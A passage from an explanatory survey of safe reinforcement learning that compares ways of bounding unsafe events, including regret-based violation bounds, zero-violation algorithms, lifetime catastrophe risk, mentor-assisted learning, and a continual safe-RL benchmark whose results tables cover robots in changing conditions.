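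A cap on the number of large violations also doesn't limit when they can happen. A system with a cap of 24 could have its 24th in the ten-millionth episode. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore proposes a stricter standard, which limits the error in each round by a function that eventually falls over the run. Many elimination algorithms, which permanently discard an option once the evidence against it is strong enough, meet this standard. The paper applies it to reward, but permanently discarding options that prove dangerous is also appealing for safety.

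Overseers can use an ordinary log to count violations by size. The counts below are for the four records, with a limit of 10 unsafe events a month.

| Months over the limit by | Steady | Early harm | Oscillating | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More than 5 events | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| More than 20 events | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The counts show the two very bad months of the early-harm system, but they make the drifting system look milder than the oscillating one because they ignore the order of events. They also cover only past behaviour, so even a very long log cannot prove that violations have ended. Proving that requires knowledge of how the system learns.

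### Bounding the number of unsafe episodes

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020), in *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, bounded the number of unsafe episodes directly. In model predictive control, a common method in industry, the controller uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. In the Bayesian version, the controller doesn't know the exact model, so it draws one at random at the start of each episode, with a higher chance of drawing models that are more likely given its data so far.

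The proof turns a bound on regret into a bound on unsafe episodes. The controller plans with limits slightly stricter than the real ones and loses reward for exceeding them. If the penalty is large enough, every unsafe episode costs at least some fixed amount of reward, c, compared with a controller that knows the true model. Therefore

expected number of unsafe episodes ≤ total regret ÷ c, rounded up

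If c is 5 and the regret after 10,000 episodes is at most 500, at most 100 episodes are unsafe. An episode counts as unsafe here if the system breaks a constraint in expectation. The result assumes that a controller that knew the true model would satisfy the stricter limits in expectation, and that the designers' initial beliefs about the machine are sound.

The regret bound grows as √N for N episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, so the number of unsafe episodes may also grow at that rate, as the number of perfect squares up to N does. A total of √N supports only a 1/√N decline in the share of unsafe episodes, whereas Wabersich and Zeilinger write that the share shrinks as 1/N. Leaving out constants, the share at a million episodes would be one in a thousand at the slower rate and one in a million at the faster one.

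They ran 100 simulated experiments on each of two tasks. In the first, cooling a network of 100 machines, the Bayesian controller never broke the temperature limits, and its regret was almost 50% lower than that of a standard controller that always used its average estimate of the model. In the second, a drone had to search for the best place to collect information in strong winds. The Bayesian controller broke the constraints by more than the standard one in the early episodes because it explored more, but its later episodes were safe.

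### Learning with no violations

Methods that keep every episode within its limit rely on a policy that the designers already know is safe. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, cite a proof that without a known safe policy, no algorithm can guarantee both safety in every episode and sublinear regret, even in very simple problems. They note that a "do-nothing" policy is often available as the safe policy.

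The algorithm mixes the known policy with a riskier one, assuming the worst about whatever it has not yet measured. Suppose the robot has a limit of 2 unsafe steps per episode, each episode has 20 steps, and the designers know the detour is safe. At worst, the short route is unsafe at all 20 steps. The robot can still try it in a randomly chosen 10% of episodes, because the average would then be at most 2 unsafe steps per episode. Once the data show that the short route has at most 10 unsafe steps, the robot can use it 20% of the time. As this upper estimate falls towards the true figure of 8, the share rises towards 25%, which is the share under the best permitted policy.

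The robot never has a violation, because its expected cost is always within the limit, but up to one in ten of the first episodes could be unsafe throughout.

An earlier paper, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), achieved zero violation with high probability while keeping regret to the order of √K. Its algorithm runs only the known policy until it has enough data. It then adds a margin for uncertainty to every cost estimate and chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that still meet the limit. It also overestimates rewards, because overestimating costs alone would keep it from exploring.

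*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) keeps the guarantee of zero violation and reduces the loss of reward by using tighter margins. Its regret bound is lower than that of the best earlier method by a factor of √H, where H is the number of steps per episode. In a test with three states and 30-step episodes, neither method had any violations in 200,000 episodes, and the new one had lower regret. The new method must still start by running the known policy for a number of episodes proportional to 1 ÷ (limit − known policy's cost)². Halving the gap between that policy's cost and the limit therefore makes this phase four times as long.

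Some methods aim to keep the system safe in every state it enters, rather than limit the expected harm in an episode. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that the designers supply a set of safe states and a limit on how quickly safety can change from one state to the next. Suppose a robot's safety score must be at least 6 and can fall by at most 2 per metre. If the score is known to be at least 10 at one spot, every point within 2 metres is safe, since 10 − 2 × 2 = 6. The robot uses this reasoning to expand the area it can explore and, with high probability, never enters an unsafe state. But if the score can actually fall by 5 per metre, a point judged safe 2 metres away could have a score of 0.

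Most of these proofs cover small, finite environments. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended guarantees of safety throughout learning to continuous environments, where a robot's position and speed can take any value. Their method draws a finite set of plausible models of how the robot moves and requires each plan to be safe under all of them. They prove that this keeps the robot safe with high probability under certain regularity conditions, and report safe exploration in simulation and on real robots.

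### A fixed ceiling on total violation

When the designers know only that a safe policy exists, the system has to find it and may break the limit while searching. Liu and colleagues showed that the total violation can still stay below a constant, however long the run. Their second algorithm uses a limit stricter than the real one by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. Over K episodes, these margins add up to about √K, enough to cancel the system's errors in estimating the quantity being limited.

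This ceiling applies to the signed sum, so, like Yu and Neely's, it allows violations to recur forever.

Stradi and colleagues proved a constant upper bound on positive-part violation. Their algorithm first learns only to reduce violations, while a second algorithm directs it towards the constraint it is breaking most. Once its record is clearly below the limits, it combines the policies it has tried into one safe policy, which it then uses as its known starting point. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two-stage approach for systems with several goals. With high probability, violations occur only in the first stage and then stop.

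The first stage can be very long, though. Stradi and colleagues' bound on its length is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. For 10-step episodes, a ρ of one unsafe step and a δ of 1%, a single term of the bound comes to about 45 billion episodes. The actual number could be far smaller, but for any run that is likely to take place, a constant ceiling this high is a weaker guarantee than a ceiling of √K.

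### The price of stricter guarantees

Some of the extra regret is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues constructed two simple problems and proved that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T on one must have regret of at least the order of √T ÷ ρ on the other. Halving ρ, the room below the limit, therefore doubles this minimum regret.

The algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* gives up some reward to maintain a safety margin that shrinks over time. The margin is proportional to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number, so a run must be 64 times as long to halve it. After enough episodes the violation is exactly zero, but the lost reward adds up to the order of 100,000 over a million episodes.

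A stricter requirement also lengthens the search for a good policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy when that policy may exceed the limit slightly and when it may not exceed it at all. The stricter requirement multiplies the bound on this number by H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps in an episode and ζ describes how much room the limit leaves. With 30-step episodes and a ζ of 3, this is a factor of 100. Both requirements apply only to the policy found at the end, so a system could meet the stricter one after breaking the limit many times during the search.

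## What if a single event cannot be undone?

Using totals, averages or regret assumes that the run continues after an unsafe event, so that later steps can add to the total or lower the average. A drone that crashes beyond repair has no later steps. A drone can have at most one such crash, so the useful measure is the probability that it has one.

Some irreversible harms still add up. If a fleet of robotic taxis keeps operating after a fatal crash, a second death makes things worse, so the total is worth knowing. The chance of at least one event matters more than the total when an event would end the run, or when overseers consider even one intolerable.

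### From risk per step to lifetime risk

Suppose that a system that has survived so far has a probability p of a fatal event at each step. Its chance of surviving one step is 1 − p, its chance of surviving two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on. Over n steps,

lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the result when p is one in 10,000.

| Steps | Summed risk (n × p) | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
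| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The average risk per step is 0.01% in every row. The summed risk is close to the lifetime risk while both are small, but it keeps growing after the lifetime risk has levelled off near 100%. To keep the lifetime risk over 10,000 steps at 1%, p would have to be about one in a million.

A log with no fatal events is weak evidence that the risk is very low. If the chance of a fatal event were 3 in 10,000 at each step, a system would still have about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 steps without one, so a clean record of that length cannot rule out a slightly lower risk with 95% confidence. At 3 in 10,000, the next 10,000 steps would have about a 95% chance of including a fatal event.

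If the risk changes from step to step, the chance of survival is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ), whatever the order of the steps. Suppose that each unsafe event in the four records had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being serious enough to shut the service down for good. All four systems would have the same risk of shutdown over the ten months, 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%. But after one month, the risk would already be 5.4% for the early-harm system and only 0.1% for the drifting one.

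### A vanishing average is not enough

A learning system's risk may fall as it gains experience. Suppose the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1), so that it is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. The chance of surviving T steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The summed risk grows only logarithmically, far more slowly than √T, and the average risk tends to zero. But the chance of survival tends to zero as well.

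If the risk is instead 1/(t + 1)², similar cancelling gives a survival chance of (T + 2) ÷ (2T + 2), which stays above one half.

| Steps | Average risk, 1/(t + 1) | Survival, 1/(t + 1) | Average risk, 1/(t + 1)² | Survival, 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 9.1% | 5.6% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.65% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 50.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.00006% | 50.00% |

Of the two cases, only the squared risk has a sum that stays below a fixed number, 0.65. In general, a system has some chance of surviving forever only if its summed risk stays below a fixed number and no single step is certain to be fatal.

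The difference also determines whether practice in a simulator can make a system permanently safe. If the first 99 steps are in a simulator, the system with the squared risk has a less than 1% chance of ever failing after that. The other system is still almost certain to fail eventually, with about a 0.01% chance of surviving until step one million.

### Multiplying instead of adding

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error as well as a large-scale disaster. An agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent aims to maximise the product of these payoffs instead of their sum.

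Suppose a robot's payoff at each step is its chance of completing that step, and a single failure ends the run. Robot A has a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, while robot B has a payoff of 1 at 999 steps and 0 at the other. Both have a total of 999 and an average of 0.999, but robot A has a 37% chance of completing the run (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and robot B is certain to fail.

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor, such as a backup driver or a supervising doctor, whom the agent can ask what to do:

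regret = the mentor's chance of surviving the run − the agent's chance

The goal is subconstant regret, which means that regret over the whole run approaches zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. This is much stricter than requiring the average regret per step to approach zero. An average can look good even when the agent is likely to fail, and this is true even of a geometric mean, which multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them. An agent with only a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 steps has a geometric mean payoff of about 0.995, the 1,000th root of 0.01.

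The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Why traps defeat ordinary guarantees

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell" for agents that can learn only by trying things. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell them apart before choosing and cannot undo its choice, so no algorithm can guarantee it a good result.

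Most regret guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, and others assume that it returns to a starting state after each episode. The zero-violation methods of Liu and colleagues and of Stradi and colleagues depend on such resets.

Regret can also fail to reflect a trap if it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent stuck in "Hell" then has no further regret, because no action would help. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 definition avoids this by comparing the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and follows a separate path. If the mentor reaches "Heaven", where the reward is 1 per step, and the agent ends up in "Hell", where it is 0, the agent's regret is T − 1.

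*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that pursuing even a modest goal can destroy an agent. The goal is to eventually do as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, in any environment a computer could simulate. An agent that achieves this can never permanently give up any course of action, because trying it once more might bring maximum reward forever. If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. With endless attempts, it is certain to be destroyed unless it first loses the ability to take that course of action, which the researchers call being "incapacitated". The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximum reward forever.

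The same problem affects the optimistic algorithms that retry every action infinitely often. They may retry a bad action so rarely that it hardly affects their regret. But if each retry has a 10% chance of being fatal, just 20 retries reduce the chance of survival to 12%.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that it can be reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, and that researchers need a different standard of success. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, although in theory he might have been missing a great benefit. The standard they propose is matching the performance of a mentor. Their agent explores only by letting the mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and defers to it less and less often. The agent is an idealisation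 because it has to keep track of the probability of every environment that a computer could simulate.

### What asking for help can guarantee

Access to a mentor is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that if an agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

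The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the riskier action never has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and gets about half of them wrong. Each wrong guess adds very little risk, but over a million steps the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

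To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes. They also assume "local generalisation", which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, taking the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, distance has to be defined so that the two spots are far apart.

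The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following and updates the weights when it asks the mentor a question. At each step, it picks a policy from the list and checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a similar situation. The agent acts if the mentor has, and otherwise asks the mentor. Learning the mentor's policy limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the danger of each one. If the agent makes at most 500 mistakes, each with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, they add at most 0.5 percentage points to the lifetime risk.

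The definition of "similar" becomes stricter as the planned run gets longer, which is how the total risk can shrink even though the agent takes more steps. If n is the number of features that describe a situation, then apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With one feature and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten features, they give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the agent would ask on 72% of steps and could still be much less safe than the mentor. Most real situations need far more than ten features, so the result mainly proves that safe learning is possible in principle.

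An agent that only avoids catastrophe might be useless. The 2025 paper proved that an agent can also earn a high reward in a single run without resets, a question the 2024 paper had left open. If each of T steps has a reward between 0 and 1, leaving the mentor's path can reduce the total reward by at most about T. The expected loss is therefore at most about T times the added risk of leaving that path. If that risk tends to zero as T grows, so does the average loss per step. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is.

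### Learning without a mentor

People may be unable to supervise every deployed system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy, which works well in familiar situations, or does nothing and receives a reward of zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with distance from familiar situations.

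If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a single action taken without checking the situation can provably have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms begin with such an action, because they try every option once. But caution cannot help if every situation is far from familiar ones, because the agent then has no safe way to discover where acting would be beneficial.

The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows harm. If situations are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, its expected regret is sublinear. This is a weaker guarantee than the mentor result, where total regret approaches zero. The method also assumes that abstaining is safe, which is plausible for a chatbot that can decline a request but not for a fast-moving car.

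A more practical system, PAINT, learns to recognise when a robot cannot recover by itself and then asks a person to intervene. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) reports that PAINT completed more tasks and needed fewer interventions than earlier methods, although people still had to label thousands of states as reversible or irreversible. This approach suits a robot that someone can set upright again, but a person called after a fatal crash cannot undo it.

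### Reversibility as a definition of safety

A simpler rule would forbid anything the system cannot undo. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proposes a version that allows some risk. It calls a policy δ-safe if the system, when recalled, can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. A helicopter learning to fly would have to stay in conditions from which it could probably land.

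The lifetime formula applies here too. If a helicopter has a 99% chance of returning from each flight, its chance of returning from all 100 flights is only 37%.

Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) object in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* that the definition is too strict, because some tasks have no reverse action and in others nobody wants the robot to come back. Ray and colleagues also reject it as a general definition, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, removing a tumour is irreversible, and a rescue robot may have to drop down a ledge it cannot climb back up. The definition can also be too lenient, because a robot that injures someone and then drives back to its starting point still satisfies it.

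The product objective avoids this objection because it counts irreparable harm rather than irreversible change. Removing a tumour is irreversible, but a surgeon acting as mentor can show the agent when to do it. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes.

Pecka and colleagues specified the harmful outcomes directly. Their tracked rescue robot had to learn to cross a wooden pallet without toppling, landing hard or hitting its sensors. They tested each candidate policy in a deliberately pessimistic simulator before running it on the real robot. When they removed the safety constraint in simulation, the learning method produced faster crossings, but almost all were unsafe.

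## What do totals show when conditions keep changing?

Most guarantees described so far assume that the problem stays the same, so that a learning system can gradually approach one best policy. After deployment, both the conditions and the limit can change, so the safest available policy in spring may be dangerous by autumn. Regret then depends heavily on the standard of comparison, and under one common standard a system that has stopped being safe can still score perfectly.

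### One best policy for the whole run

Static regret compares a system with the best single policy for the entire run, chosen with hindsight. In terms of cost,

static regret = the system's total cost − the total cost of the best single policy

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips and can go north or south. For the first 600 trips, the north route is safe and roadworks on the south route cause one unsafe event per trip. The roadworks then move to the north route, so the south route is safe for the last 400 trips. North is the best single route, with 400 unsafe trips compared with 600 for south. A robot that always goes north therefore has zero static regret, even though every one of its last 400 trips is unsafe.

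*Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan, 2020) describes a similar problem for systems that can choose intermediate settings. If the best setting is 10 in the first half of a run and 20 in the second, and the loss is the squared distance from the best setting, the best single choice is 15. That choice loses 25 in every round, while a system that switched from 10 to 20 halfway would lose nothing. A system designed for low static regret therefore aims for 15, which is not the best setting in either half.

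### Standards that move

Dynamic regret lets the standard change from round to round:

dynamic regret = the system's total cost − the total cost of a chosen sequence of policies

A standard is harder to match the more it moves. Yi and colleagues measure its movement by path length, P, the sum of the distances between consecutive decisions in the sequence. Over T rounds, the best possible guarantee is of the order of √(T × (1 + P)). If the delivery robot's decision is its chance of going south, a standard that switches once has a path length of 1, and the formula gives about 45 for 1,000 trips. If the standard switches after every trip, the formula gives 1,000, which guarantees nothing.

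Another approach measures how much the losses from each decision change, instead of how much the best decision changes. Si Salem (2026) points out in *Bandits in Flux* that neither measure can replace the other. If ice makes both routes more dangerous by the same amount, the losses change but the best route stays the same. If the routes are almost equally safe, tiny changes in risk can keep switching which one is best.

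Dynamic regret can compare a system's harm with the harm from the safest action in each round, chosen in hindsight. If a safe action existed in every round, the harm from those actions is zero, so dynamic regret equals the system's total harm. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) warn in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* that competing with the best decision for each round can lead a system to fit random noise.

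In the drifting record, the monthly count rises from 1 to 19, and the system's regret depends on the standard used for comparison. If conditions worsened so much that even the best policy would have caused 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 unsafe events, the system's dynamic regret is zero. If the best policy would have caused one a month throughout, the system's dynamic regret is 90. Regret helps to separate poor learning from hard conditions, but it does not replace the total, because the people affected suffered 100 unsafe events in both cases.

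Interval regret compares the system with the best fixed policy for each unbroken stretch of the run. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) explains that a single best decision is a more plausible standard over a short stretch than over a whole run. Gradu and colleagues define adaptive regret as the largest regret over any stretch. This measure requires no model of how or when conditions change.

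The table compares the robot that always goes north with two others. One switches to the south route 20 trips after the change. The other switches immediately but takes the wrong route on every 50th trip throughout the run.

| | Never adapts | Adapts 20 trips late | Errs every 50th trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trips | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Static regret | 0 | −380 | −380 |
| Dynamic regret (one switch) | 400 | 20 | 20 |
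| Largest regret over any stretch | 400 | 20 | 12 |
| Largest regret over any 20 trips | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Static regret ranks the robots correctly, but it gives the robot that never adapts a score of zero, which looks like success. Dynamic regret shows that robot's failure to adapt. Only the interval measures distinguish the burst of 20 unsafe trips from the 20 scattered ones.

However, guarantees on interval regret are weak for short bursts of unsafe rounds. For general convex losses, the best guarantees are on the order of √n for a stretch of n rounds. Suppose regret is guaranteed to be at most 5√n and the loss is at most 1 per round. For a stretch of 25 rounds, the limit is 25, which a system could not exceed even if every round were unsafe. The guarantee therefore does not rule out any burst of up to 25 rounds.

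Wang and colleagues proved that the best possible interval regret does not, in general, guarantee the best possible dynamic regret, contrary to what researchers had widely assumed. A proof that derives one guarantee from the other must divide the run into stretches. With many short stretches, the regret allowed in each adds up to a large total, but with a few long ones, a fixed policy matches a moving standard poorly. In their worst case for linear losses, a standard with a path length of 1 leaves dynamic regret of the order of T^(3/5), or about 4,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the best methods. The assumption holds for some simpler problems, including choosing from a fixed list of actions when the losses are linear.

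Physical systems are harder still because the effects of an action can last. A drone's controller should change slowly so that its earlier actions don't interfere with its new plan, but it has to change quickly when the wind changes. Gradu and colleagues proved that, because of this conflict, adaptive regret must grow at least as fast as √T in the worst case, even for types of loss that normally allow much lower regret.

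### When the limit moves too

A standard for safe learning also has to stay within the limit, either in every round or only on average, and it matters which. Suppose the limit is 2 unsafe steps per episode. A robot's short route has no unsafe steps in summer and 4 in winter, and earns a reward of 10 in both. A detour is always safe and earns 6. Over 500 summer and 500 winter episodes, always taking the short route averages 2 unsafe steps per episode. That meets the limit on average, even though every winter episode has 4 unsafe steps, twice the limit.

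A robot that meets the limit in both seasons can take the short route only half the time in winter, for an average reward of 8. Its regret against the on-average standard is 500 × 2 = 1,000 and grows every winter. All of this regret comes from meeting the limit in both seasons.

Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that, under this on-average standard, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than the length of the run if the constraints can change arbitrarily. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) avoid this limit by letting the guarantee weaken as conditions change more. Their bounds on regret and positive-part violation are of the order of √T + C, where C is the sum of how far each episode's average rewards or costs are from one fixed set of values.

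This works well for brief disturbances but badly for a single permanent change. In the delivery example, the costs of both routes differ from their original values on all 400 trips of the second phase, so C is 800 over the 1,000 trips, while the path length of the best route is only 1. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) also objects that C counts changes in rewards as well as constraints, and asks whether guarantees could weaken only when the constraints change.

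Si Salem sets a stricter standard, comparing the system with a sequence of decisions that meets the limit in every round, but measures violation more leniently, using signed violation, which allows offsets. This fits poorly with the paper's warning that even rare violations can do serious damage. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds positive-part violation when costs vary randomly around stable averages. When costs can change arbitrarily, it bounds only the signed sum and compares the system's reward with a fraction of the best possible reward.

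Slow changes are easier to handle because a Lagrangian penalty can follow a slowly moving limit without large swings. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a violation bound of order √(Tδ) + Tδ, where δ measures how much the constraint changes per round. With T = 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is 110, compared with 1,000 for arbitrary changes.

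### Robots that are damaged and repaired

Experiments on safety under changing conditions are fairly new. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give the example of a Mars rover that has to adapt to worn parts and new terrain. When the rover returns to familiar terrain, it should not have to relearn how to cross it. Losing an old skill while learning a new one is called catastrophic forgetting.

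They built three simulated tests. In the first, a two-legged "cheetah" earns reward for running but incurs a cost of 1 at every step above 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, the simulator removes a leg or restores the robot to full health, in a sequence of eight phases. In the second, a four-legged "ant" goes through the same sequence with two legs missing at a time and a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. In the third, a robot arm spends two million steps each on turning off a tap, pressing a button and closing a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in its way, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

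The researchers compared eight methods, with five runs of each:

- PPO ignores cost and has no special protection against forgetting.
- CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID try to keep the average cost below a limit.
- PPO+EWC and experience replay try to preserve old skills. EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Experience replay mixes old data into each update.
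- Safe EWC and CF-EWC, the researchers' own methods, try to do both. Safe EWC adds a penalty to PPO+EWC by subtracting five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC gives less protection to weights associated with unsafe behaviour.

Forgetting is the reward at the end of one visit to a task minus the reward at the start of the next. If a robot's reward is 2,000 before a change and 1,500 when the old conditions return, forgetting is 500. Normalised forgetting divides this by the rise in reward during learning. Total cost is the sum of all costs on a task divided by the number of visits. The table shows the cheetah's results, averaged over its three conditions, with standard deviations where the researchers reported them.

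| Method | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 ± 559 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 ± 120 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 ± 335 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 ± 330 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 ± 556 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Experience replay | 505 ± 295 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 ± 241 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
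| CF-EWC | 2,067 ± 610 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

The three safe-learning methods had 89–93% lower costs than PPO. Coursey and colleagues conclude that such methods tend to forget more, and that methods designed to remember tend to be less safe. PPO+EWC, which is designed to remember, clearly fits the second claim because its cost was close to PPO's. Experience replay, also designed to remember, had a low cost mainly because it barely learned to run. The evidence that safe-learning methods forget more comes largely from CPO, since CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO or PPO+EWC.

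The results for the ant and the arm are also mixed. Experience replay is missing because it ran out of memory.

| Method | Ant: final reward | Ant: forgetting | Ant: total cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: forgetting | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 ± 414 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 | 89% ± 17 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 2,709 ± 118 | 0.303 | 886 ± 86 | 85% ± 24 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
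| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,676 ± 95 | 0.001 | 1,010 ± 369 | 12% ± 22 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 ± 93 | 0.013 | 801 ± 83 | 1% ± 2 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO+EWC | 3,645 ± 332 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 | 88% ± 17 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 ± 72 | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 | 14% ± 24 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| CF-EWC | 3,740 ± 266 | 0.006 | 11,209 ± 1,457 | 79% ± 19 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

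Safe EWC had by far the lowest cost on the ant, but it rarely completed the arm's tasks. Costs on the arm varied so much that the ranking of methods by cost is uncertain. The arm's forgetting scores are also hard to interpret for methods that learned almost nothing. CPPO-PID's score of −0.618 would normally indicate a large improvement between visits, but its success rate was only 1%, so the score is one tiny number divided by another.

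Averaging over conditions also hides large differences. PPO's cost on the cheetah was 20,007 with all legs intact, 1,196 without the back leg and 903 without the front leg, probably because a damaged cheetah seldom runs fast enough to break the speed limit. If the cheetah had spent more of the run damaged, PPO would have looked much safer without learning anything about safety.

These were favourable conditions for learning, because the changes were abrupt and the timing of each one was available to the methods. Coursey and colleagues expect subtler changes to require less adaptation but be harder to detect.

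### Forgetting how to be safe

None of the scores in the tables directly measures whether a robot forgot how to be safe. The forgetting score is based on reward or task success, and total cost is averaged over all visits to a task. A robot with costs of 1,000 and then 0 on its two visits to a task gets the same score, 500, as one with costs of 0 and then 1,000, although only the second went from safe to unsafe.

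Reward can move in the opposite direction from safety. A cheetah that forgets how to run earns less reward but stays below the speed limit. Its forgetting score would be perfect if it remembered how to run but forgot to stay below that limit.

Only the graphs of cost over time show the loss of safety. CPO's cost rose sharply when the arm first moved from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. It rose sharply again when the arm later returned to the button. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as catastrophic forgetting of the safety constraint. Safe EWC had no such spikes, but its success rate was 14%, so it may just have been doing less.

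Researchers could also apply the forgetting formula to cost, by subtracting the cost per episode at the end of one visit to a task from the cost per episode at the start of the next. If an arm's cost per episode was 2 before it left a task and 30 when it returned, its safety-forgetting score would be 28. Reporting this score alongside task success would help distinguish an arm that has kept its ability to avoid the mug from one that hardly moves.

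Preserving a system's old skills does not necessarily keep it safe. CF-EWC was meant to let the robot forget unsafe behaviour, but its costs were about the same as PPO+EWC's. Coursey and colleagues therefore recommend methods that explicitly preserve what a system has learned about safety, for example by rehearsing dangerous situations.

### Bursts after a change

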